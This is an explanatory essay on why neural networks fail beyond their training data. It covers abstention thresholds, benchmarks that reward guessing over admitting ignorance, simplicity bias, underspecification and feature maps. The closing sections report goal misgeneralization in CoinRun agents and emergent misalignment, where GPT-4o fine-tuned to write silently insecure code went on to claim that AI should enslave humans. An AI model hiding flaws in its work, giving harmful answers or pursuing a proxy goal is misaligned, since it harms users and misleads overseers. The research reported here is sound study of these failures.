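A softmax trained on cats and dogs estimates only the probability of each class given that the picture shows one of the two. If it assigns 99% to "cat", but there is a 50% chance that the picture shows neither animal, the answer "cat" has a 49.5% chance of being right, and the system should abstain. The training set doesn't determine the probability that a new picture shows a cat or a dog. That estimate has to come from auxiliary examples, assumptions about distance from the training data, or someone who knows where the system will be used.

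### Scores that reward guessing

Language models can usually abstain by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage this. Most of the main benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Under Chow's rule, the threshold for these payoffs is zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing earns an average of 0.003 points more than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

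Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One admits when it is unsure. The other guesses whenever it is unsure, and its guesses are right a quarter of the time.

| Scoring of wrong answers | Admits ignorance | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 70 |
| −4 points | 60 | −50 |

A developer who picks models by the first score will pick the one that gives 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They think adding a few separate tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) would leave the incentive to guess in place. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores 0, the confidence threshold for answering is c/(1 + c). A test can therefore set the threshold at 50% with a penalty of 1, or at 90% with a penalty of 9.

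The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the incentive exists, not how strongly real models respond to it. The Llama 2 fine-tuning experiments described earlier give some evidence that models do respond, since the model learned to guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions depending on how abstaining was scored. But in those experiments the rewards directly changed the model's weights, while benchmarks often influence a model only through its developers' choices.

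Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. A model that imitates text well gives valid statements more probability than invalid ones, so it can also classify statements as valid or invalid. They prove that the model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies statements. Random facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

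A model can still avoid false answers, because the bound applies only to models that closely imitate their training text. A model that always answers "I don't know", for example, makes no errors.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Counting only wrong answers is as misleading as counting only right ones, because a model that never answers makes no errors but is useless. Under this scoring rule, a system that abstains when it would have been right with probability 95% gives up an average of 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75 points.

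These losses add up when most inputs are familiar. Sun and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 11% of unfamiliar ones, on a network that labels 95% of familiar images correctly. If the system receives 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, it declines 89 of the unfamiliar ones, which saves 4 points each, or about 356 in total. It also declines 495 familiar images, which loses about 371 points. About 85% of the images it declines are therefore familiar, and with these payoffs it would score slightly higher without the detector.

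When 2% of images are unfamiliar, the detector gains nearly twice as much as it loses. The calculation also assumes that the familiar images it declines are as easy as the rest. They are probably harder, so declining them would lose less. But accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and the threshold in actual use should depend on the gains and losses from each outcome and on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

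Abstaining may also cause harm. A radiology system can pass a scan to a doctor, but a car travelling at speed has to do something, and braking hard can cause an accident. If abstaining loses 3 points and a wrong answer loses 4, the confidence that Chow's rule requires for answering falls from 80% to 20%. The system then has to act on a doubtful prediction for many inputs, so the default that prediction follows matters again.

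## Whether a network's built-in preferences justify its extrapolations

A system that has to answer could use whatever its network returns instead of choosing between defaults. The argument for this relies on the network's inductive bias, which is its preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) points out that this bias comes from the architecture, the starting parameters, the training algorithm and the loss, among other things.

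1. Among the functions that fit the training data, trained networks prefer those that are simple in some sense.
2. The true rules behind the problems people care about are usually simple in the same sense.
3. So a network's answer to an unfamiliar input is probably close to the true one and deserves trust.

Researchers have good evidence for versions of both premises, but nearly all of it concerns inputs that resemble the training data.

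### Why random parameters give simple functions

A single unit has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 ways to assign outputs to them. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard normal distribution, the chances of getting these assignments are as follows.

| Function | Chance of each |
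|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input; reverse one input (4 functions) | 4.8% |
| "At least one input is 1"; its opposite | 4.2% |
| "This input is 1 and the other is 0"; the opposites (4 functions) | 3.5% |
| "Both inputs are 1"; its opposite | 1.5% |
| "Exactly one input is 1"; its opposite | 0% |

Picking one of the 16 functions at random would give each a 6.25% chance. The unit computes a constant function more than half the time, because any b that outweighs the weights gives the same output for every input. Many parameter settings therefore lead to the same simple function. A single unit cannot compute "exactly one input is 1", and a network with a hidden layer can do so only with particular combinations of weights across several units.

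In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect with seven yes-or-no inputs. These have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew 100 million sets of random parameters for a network with 10 layers of 40 tanh units, wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and measured its complexity K by a method related to file compression. The chance of getting a particular function was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$.

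The strength of this preference matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows like $2^K$, so weighting each function by $2^{-K}$ cancels the growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. With a weaker weighting of $2^{-K/2}$, functions of complexity 40 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

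Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in some tanh networks by drawing their starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets.

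Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as they would be under a uniform choice, but this bias towards simplicity was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

These results are for trained networks, whereas the $2^{-K}$ pattern describes untrained ones. To connect the two, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the initial probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. Training therefore seems to preserve much of the initial preference, although they do not rule out that it also adds other preferences.

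On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider distribution of starting weights also led to more test errors. The researchers could not repeat the full calculation on these datasets because the problems are too large, so for images they rely partly on the resemblance to the Boolean case.

### How far this evidence carries

None of these experiments tests an input far from the training data. In the Boolean problem, the test inputs are those of the 128 possible inputs that were not used for training. In the image problems, they come from the same collection as the training images. The researchers also identify a function only by its labels on the training and test inputs. Two networks that give the same label to every MNIST digit but different labels to random static therefore count as the same function, and we cannot use that function's simplicity to decide which network labels the static correctly.

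The results also concern functions with a few discrete outputs, whereas the toy problem is regression with a continuous function. An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), names such regression as an important subject for further research.

Two networks can share a preference for simple functions on familiar inputs and still extrapolate differently. The strongly biased tanh networks and the ReLU networks had nearly the same preferences among Boolean functions. Yet the earlier results on activation functions show that as a numerical input grows, a tanh network's output levels off, while a ReLU network's continues in a straight line.

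### Whether real problems are simple

The usual way to make the second premise precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 binary strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs.

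The main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem from Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, is that real data have order, while the theorem's uniform average consists almost entirely of data without it. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB but needed 837 MB after the researchers shuffled the data, so much of the saving came from order in the text. For recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 GB before shuffling and 9.69 GB after.

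Learning depends more directly on whether the *labels* are simple given the inputs. A trained classifier can compress the labels, because a label takes few bits to record if the classifier gave it a high probability. For example, directly recording the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 90%, recording them takes about 7,600 bits plus the size of the network. The network therefore saves space if it can be stored in fewer than about 158,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues saved space this way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

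The researchers also tested whether one network's preferences suit very different problems. They arranged the columns of tables about subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays as pixels in images, then trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for pictures, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but they still predicted the labels well. Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 networks produced repetitive sequences more often than irregular ones.

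This supports the second premise well for ordinary inputs. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the learning problems they discuss from failures on out-of-distribution inputs, which their measurements do not cover.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* disputes the premise that simpler solutions generalize better when the problem is hard. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a simple solution that seems to work is more likely to depend on a superficial cue.

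### A guarantee for familiar inputs

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, combines the two premises into an explanation of why large networks work. He recommends a soft inductive bias, which allows every function but prefers some to others. A mathematical bound shows why a preference for simple functions can help. If a trained classifier can be described in K bits and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

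$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, a description of 5,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 18.6 percentage points. The bound does not include the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a useful guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

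Like the earlier bound for empirical risk minimisation, this one covers only the average error on inputs from the training distribution.

Wilson's own example of a soft bias shows how little the bound says about distant inputs. He takes a polynomial with many terms and adds a penalty that grows with the power of x:

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. He says that if the data lie on a straight line, the model will prefer the line because it has the lowest penalty. This is true if the penalty leaves out the constant and the slope, but not if it includes them, as the formula does.

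In the toy problem, every polynomial up to the fourth power that fits the four pairs has the form

$$2x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4).$$

With γ = 2, the straight line (c = 0) has a penalty of 8, while the curve with c = 0.0177 has a penalty of about 4.5. The curve's penalty is lower because its coefficient for x is smaller, which reduces the penalty by more than the higher powers add. The curve stays within 0.02 of the line between x = 1 and x = 4, but at x = 100.5 it returns about 1.6 million, while the line returns 201.

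Both versions of the penalty favour low powers of x, and the difference between them is barely noticeable on familiar inputs. A ReLU network could not follow this curve, because its output must eventually become a straight line. But small differences in slope that do not matter near the data can still produce large differences in output far away.

### Simple in which language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a translator, so the complexities in the two languages differ by at most about the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters for a large dataset, since a 10,000-bit translator is tiny compared with, for example, the 3 billion bits of compressed Amazon reviews.

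The choice of description language can matter a great deal for the prediction at one distant input. Suppose that in one language the rule y = 2x takes 20 bits, and that adding the wave 9 sin(πx) takes another 30. A language built around the quantity w = y − 9 sin(πx) could reverse the two rules' lengths. At x = 100.5, the rule without the wave gives 201 and the rule with it gives 210. A learner that weights each rule by $2^{-K}$, where K is the rule's length in bits, favours 201 by about a billion to one in the first language and 210 by the same odds in the second. The four training pairs fit both rules, so they do not change the odds.

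A defender can reply that some languages are better than others. The same kinds of network succeed on photographs, text and tables, which would be a strange coincidence if their preferences were unrelated to the world. Mingard and colleagues suggest that these preferences "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world". This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks all languages are equally good, but the successes are mostly on familiar inputs, so they support the network's language only for those inputs.

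Even if everyone agrees on the language, the true rule can be simple over the training range and more complicated beyond it. A straight line is the shortest rule that fits the spring's four light weights, but it is wrong at 100.5 kilograms if the metal deforms before then.

### Sine or polynomial

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, test the inference with two rules that nearly coincide on the training data. One is sin(x). The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

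$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

For training inputs between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007. The test inputs run from π to 3π, where the sine keeps returning to zero and the polynomial climbs to about 796.

The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units to predict sin x. One version took x as input, and the other took the pair (sin x, cos x), produced from x by a fixed transformation called a feature map. Both versions had an average error of 0.3% in the training range. In the test range, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the feature map. These errors are relative to the average size of the true values, so always predicting 0 would give an error of 100%, lower than that of the network given x.

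The feature map works because it places x and x + 2π at the same point on a circle. Every test input then has the same features as a possible training input, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

When trained on the polynomial's values instead, the network made similar predictions. Its test error was 154.3% measured against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial. Most mathematicians would call both rules simple, and sin(x) can be written in six characters. But the tanh network's predictions followed neither rule and levelled off. If its preferences are for simple functions, they use a sense of "simple" in which these true rules are not the simplest. This is the weak point of the argument, because both premises must use the word in the same sense.

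A second pair of rules shows the role of the feature map more clearly. The functions x² and $4^{x-1}$ agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and are similar in between, but at x = 10 they give 100 and 262,144. Plotting log y against log x turns x² into a straight line, and plotting log y against x does the same for $4^{x-1}$. Aguilar and colleagues added noise to the training data and fitted straight lines to the transformed data. With the matching transformation, the test errors were 3.2% for x² and 12.8% for the exponential. With the wrong one, they were above 9,999% and 99.8%.

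The researchers also prove a limit on how well any method can tell two such rules apart. Suppose the rules differ by ε on average (in the root-mean-square sense) over the training range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n examples. Then no test can identify both rules correctly with a probability above

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 examples, the limit is 52%, and with 40,000 examples it is 84%. More data eventually separates any two given rules that differ in the training range.

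Pretraining can also give a network a preference. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9% and without a feature map. But it also predicted a sine wave when given values from the polynomial, so its preference for repeating patterns was right only for the sine. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, had an error of 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given sin x and cos x, with the same weights both times.

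### Scientific data

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the comparison on four scientific problems. The first two results in the table are average errors (lower is better), and the other two are AUROC values (higher is better).

| Task | Training data | Test data | Original inputs | Chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reaction rates | Concentrations from 0.4 to 1.2 | Other concentrations up to 2.0 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
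| Orbital periods of exoplanets | 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their star | 481 planets further out | 79.0% | 3.8% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | Yeast | Tuberculosis bacterium | 0.459 | 0.750 |
| Finding tumours in stained tissue | Three hospitals | Another hospital | 0.754 | 0.984 |

For the planets, the features were the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. Kepler's third law is a straight line in these quantities, and the fitted exponents were 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. For DNA, the features reflected the three-letter code in which genes specify proteins. For the tissue images, the researchers used a model of how dyes absorb light to give all the images the same staining.

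The improvement in the first two rows comes partly from the feature map and partly from replacing the network with linear regression. A network given the same features still had an error of 16.9% on reaction rates and 60.9% on orbital periods. It fitted the training range well but did not continue the straight line beyond it. Good features therefore help only if the model also extrapolates correctly as a function of those features.

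On the tissue images, standardising the colours of each image without any model of dyes worked just as well, with an AUROC of 0.987. Randomly changing the colours lowered the AUROC to 0.631. The tissue result probably depended on removing the colour differences between hospitals, which several methods can do.

These experiments show what a designer gains from knowing the right features. They are weaker evidence that a designer can find those features, since Kepler's law and the genetic code were already known. Training did not reliably find them either. In a task with repeating sequences, the researchers gave some networks waves with adjustable periods that could match the true one, but gradient descent often settled on other periods, and the networks failed on later positions.

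A partly correct choice can also lead to poor extrapolation. On an artificial periodic problem, a 10% error in the frequency raised the test error from 0.008 to 0.258, while the error in the training range fell from 0.008 to 0.004. In another version of the problem, transforming only some of four interacting inputs was worse than transforming none.

A few examples from just beyond the training range can help a designer choose features. In 300 trials with the sine, the researchers tested four sets of features on such examples and picked the right set every time. Cross-validation within the range picked it 81.3% of the time. Testing this way gives evidence about extrapolation, but only if such examples are available and the rule doesn't change further out.

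### Orbits without Newton's force

Accurate predictions do not show that a network has learned the rule a scientist would use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, illustrates this with planetary motion. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton explained them with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. The researchers trained a model on orbits and tested whether it had learned the force that explains them.

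Researchers used a method called an inductive bias probe to test how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of data about a new task. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet, because the force follows from quantities it already uses. One model predicted orbits well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, it did not recover Newton's law.

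They found a related pattern in the board game Othello, where models tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next rather than the full board position. Knowing the legal moves is enough for the training task of producing them, but different positions can allow the same moves.

The orbit result counts against a common version of the argument from inductive bias, which holds that a network that predicts well has probably found the simple law behind the data. Newton's law is very short, yet the model did not use it. The result doesn't show that the model's orbit predictions are bad, or that every network would fail in this way. A network can extrapolate correctly for some distance without representing the force. But we usually trust Newton's law for an unfamiliar planet because the law holds there too, and that reason doesn't apply to a model that predicts orbits by other means.

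### Predictions as sums over training examples

We can also see more directly where a network's extrapolations come from. In 2020, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos showed that the output of a model trained by gradient descent can be written as a weighted sum over its training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) gives a short proof.

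1. A training step changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss on the training examples.
2. The effect of this step on the output at a new input x depends on the neural tangent kernel between x and each training example, here written $K_t$ because it changes during training.
3. Adding up all the steps gives the final output.

For N training examples and infinitely small steps, the result is

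$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(t)\,dt,$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network, $f_T$ is the trained one, and $\ell'_n(t)$ measures how the loss on example n would change if the output there rose slightly.

As a simple case, suppose the model f(x) = θx starts at θ = 0 and is trained on the toy problem's four pairs with squared error. The kernel is $x \cdot x_n$, and training ends at θ = 2. At x = 100.5, the four examples contribute 6.7, 26.8, 60.3 and 107.2 to the prediction of 201.

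A network described by a formula of this kind can go beyond its training examples, though people sometimes take the formula to mean that it can only recall them. In the toy case, the sum gives exactly the right answer for the unit conversion, far outside the data. Two inputs are similar in this sense when they respond to the same parameters, and this similarity can grow with distance. The kernel between 100.5 and 4 is 402, while the kernel between 4 and itself is 16. Guo and colleagues also stress that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in this sense.

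If an input isn't similar in this sense to any training example, every term in the sum is close to zero. The network's output is then roughly what it would have been before training. That output depends on the random starting parameters, so the training data doesn't support it.

Most networks avoid this extreme because they add an adjustable constant to their output, which affects the output for every input equally. If an input shares nothing else with the training examples, training changes its output by exactly as much as it changes the constant. This fits experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which the signal from strange images faded and left an output close to the average answer.

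The formula holds for any smooth model trained in this way, whether it extrapolates well or badly. Guo and colleagues extend it to the random batches and finite steps of practical training, with a small error that depends on the step size, though their assumptions exclude ReLU units. The formula is useful for extrapolation because it shows that a network's answer to a distant input is justified only if the inputs its parameters treat as similar are also similar in the ways that determine the right output. The designer of a photograph classifier usually doesn't know which inputs the network treats as similar, or whether they are similar in those ways.

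## When two rules fit the training data and disagree on new inputs

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The animal and the background each predict the label perfectly. In a new photograph of a cow on sand, they predict different labels. Cows and sand both appear in the training data, yet the data don't determine the label for this photograph. This is another case of underdetermination, but here people can name the competing rules and test which one a network follows.

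### A cow on sand

Which training example is nearest to a query, and therefore which label the query gets, depends on how much each cue counts in the distance. Suppose the query is a 100-pixel picture of a cow on sand, the cow fills 20 of those pixels, and each pixel that differs adds 1 to the squared distance. The squared distance is then 80 to a cow on grass and 20 to a camel on sand, so the nearest label is "camel". If animal pixels count more than four times as much as background pixels, the nearest label becomes "cow".

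The average answer uses neither cue. It assigns each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training data, so with equal numbers of cows and camels, both labels are equally likely.

Continuing the trend needs numbers. Let a be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let b be 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let the target be 1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Every rule

$$w_a a + w_b b, \qquad w_a + w_b = 1,$$

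fits the training data exactly, and its score for a cow on sand is $w_a - w_b$, which can be any number. Gradient descent on squared error from zero weights splits the credit equally and returns 0, an exact tie. If someone records the background as 2 and −2 instead, the same procedure returns −0.6, which means "camel". The additive pizza prices in an earlier example had the same problem when the data contained only small plain and large mushroom pizzas.

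Abstaining looks sensible, since a 50% chance of being right is far too low to justify answering under the payoffs used earlier. But the system first has to detect the conflict. A network that has learned only the background computes the same features for this picture as for a camel on sand, so neither the network's confidence nor the picture's distance from the training data will reveal the conflict.

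Most people would answer "cow" because they know what the word means, but the network receives only a 0 or a 1 in place of the word. If the same photographs came from a project to map deserts, the right output for the query would be the label for sand.

### Networks that use only the simplest cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several cues predict the label and differ in simplicity. They measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that cue alone. In one dataset with 50 coordinates, a single cut between negative and positive values of the first coordinate separates the classes. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

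To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers replaced a cue's value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example, which breaks the cue's link with the label. Randomising the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. Randomising all the complex cues had no effect, even in a test with 249 complex cues and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple cue and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy.

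The researchers repeated the test with pictures. Each image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

A preference for simple rules can be useful when every cue is equally good, but the networks kept this preference even when the simple cue was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate always did. The networks still relied on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. Training several networks and averaging their outputs did not help, because they all used the same cue.

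These datasets separate the competing cues unusually cleanly, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the extreme pattern holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say the evidence relies on partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer and establish the bias there, but the question remains unsettled for deep networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) turns to ordinary data and reports that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

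### Equally accurate networks that disagree

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, every network relied on the same cue. In other settings, the cue can vary from one training run to the next. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

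They distinguish this from a case in which relying on the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, which is evidence of a judgement that may not be clear from the rest of the picture. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, so retraining will reproduce the fault. When the problem is underspecification, a model with the right rule would score just as well, but the training procedure does not select for it.

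To test for this, they trained copies of the same network that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Then they tested the copies on damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

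| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some kinds of damage, the copies' accuracy varied more than ten times as much as on ordinary images, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Still, the choice of seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and the copies varied around that average by about 2 points.

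Disagreement about individual images was much larger. Two copies of BiT gave different labels to 9% of ordinary images from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and to 25% of the ObjectNet images. For ResNet-50 the figures were 25% and 51%. Some of this disagreement comes from lower accuracy, since two models that are often wrong have more ways to differ.

In one language experiment, researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on the task correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could not tell from the test score which models relied heavily on gender stereotypes about professions.

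Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from training. In a similar test on skin conditions, the differences between skin types were mostly small enough to be sampling noise, and the researchers call those results exploratory.

### Agents that kept their skill and missed the coin

When a network chooses actions, following the wrong cue can look like pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent (here, a network that controls a character in a game) that stays capable in a new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward.

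In one version of CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Every training level had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin. It collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

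In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The video models in an earlier section also favoured colour over shape.

The cues don't have to agree perfectly in training. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest.

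A further test showed that two parts of one agent had learned different rules. The training method uses an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor moved the character through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions the critic rated best. The agent as a whole may therefore not have learned a single goal.

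More varied training greatly reduced the failure, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location until the region containing the reward was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued to learn in the changed levels without reward information. These fixes use levels with the coin outside its usual place, so somebody had to foresee the conflict.

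### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The problem is much larger for language models, because a few thousand examples of one task don't determine how a model should behave on any other task. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that is harmful or contrary to what developers and users want.

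Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. On selected questions about other subjects, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. With the later GPT-4.1, about 50% of answers were misaligned.

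"Write insecure code when asked for code" and "give harmful answers to everyone" both fit the 6,000 examples. Only the second rule produces a harmful answer to a question about relationships or money, so the model's answer to such a question is evidence of which rule it learned. In the same way, the picture of a cow on sand tests whether a classifier learned to recognize the animal or the background.

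In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when a user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The second control changes only what the answer implies about whoever wrote it, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers.

GPT-4o did not always follow the broad rule, since most of its answers were still acceptable. Asking for answers as Python code made unacceptable answers more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected. Training appears to have changed the models' behavior generally, but the effect also depends somewhat on whether the question resembles the training examples.

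Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, question such percentages. Most studies use between a handful and about fifty questions and have another language model grade the answers. The rate depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off for a bad answer, and it may not separate harmful intent from a general loss of ability. They therefore tested eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets with 3,202 items, scored eight behaviours separately, and removed items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For twelve datasets, they also trained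 a control on the same prompts with harmless answers.

The controls showed almost no misalignment, which supports the claim that the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong, for instance in how often they deceived or discriminated. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed. Some details of these profiles might change on a second run, given how much D'Amour and colleagues' copies differed.

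### Why the broad rule wins

One explanation is that fine-tuning only wears away the safety training that developers add after pretraining. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view in its subtitle, which describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding alignment. Two results from Betley and colleagues suggest that erosion is not the full explanation. Their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment also appeared in a model that had never had safety training. This second result is less certain because the researchers had to pose each question inside a programming task, where insecure code and a misaligned answer can be hard to tell apart.

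Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that the optimiser reaches the broad rule more readily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules to find a narrow alternative. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which points to preferences the model already had.

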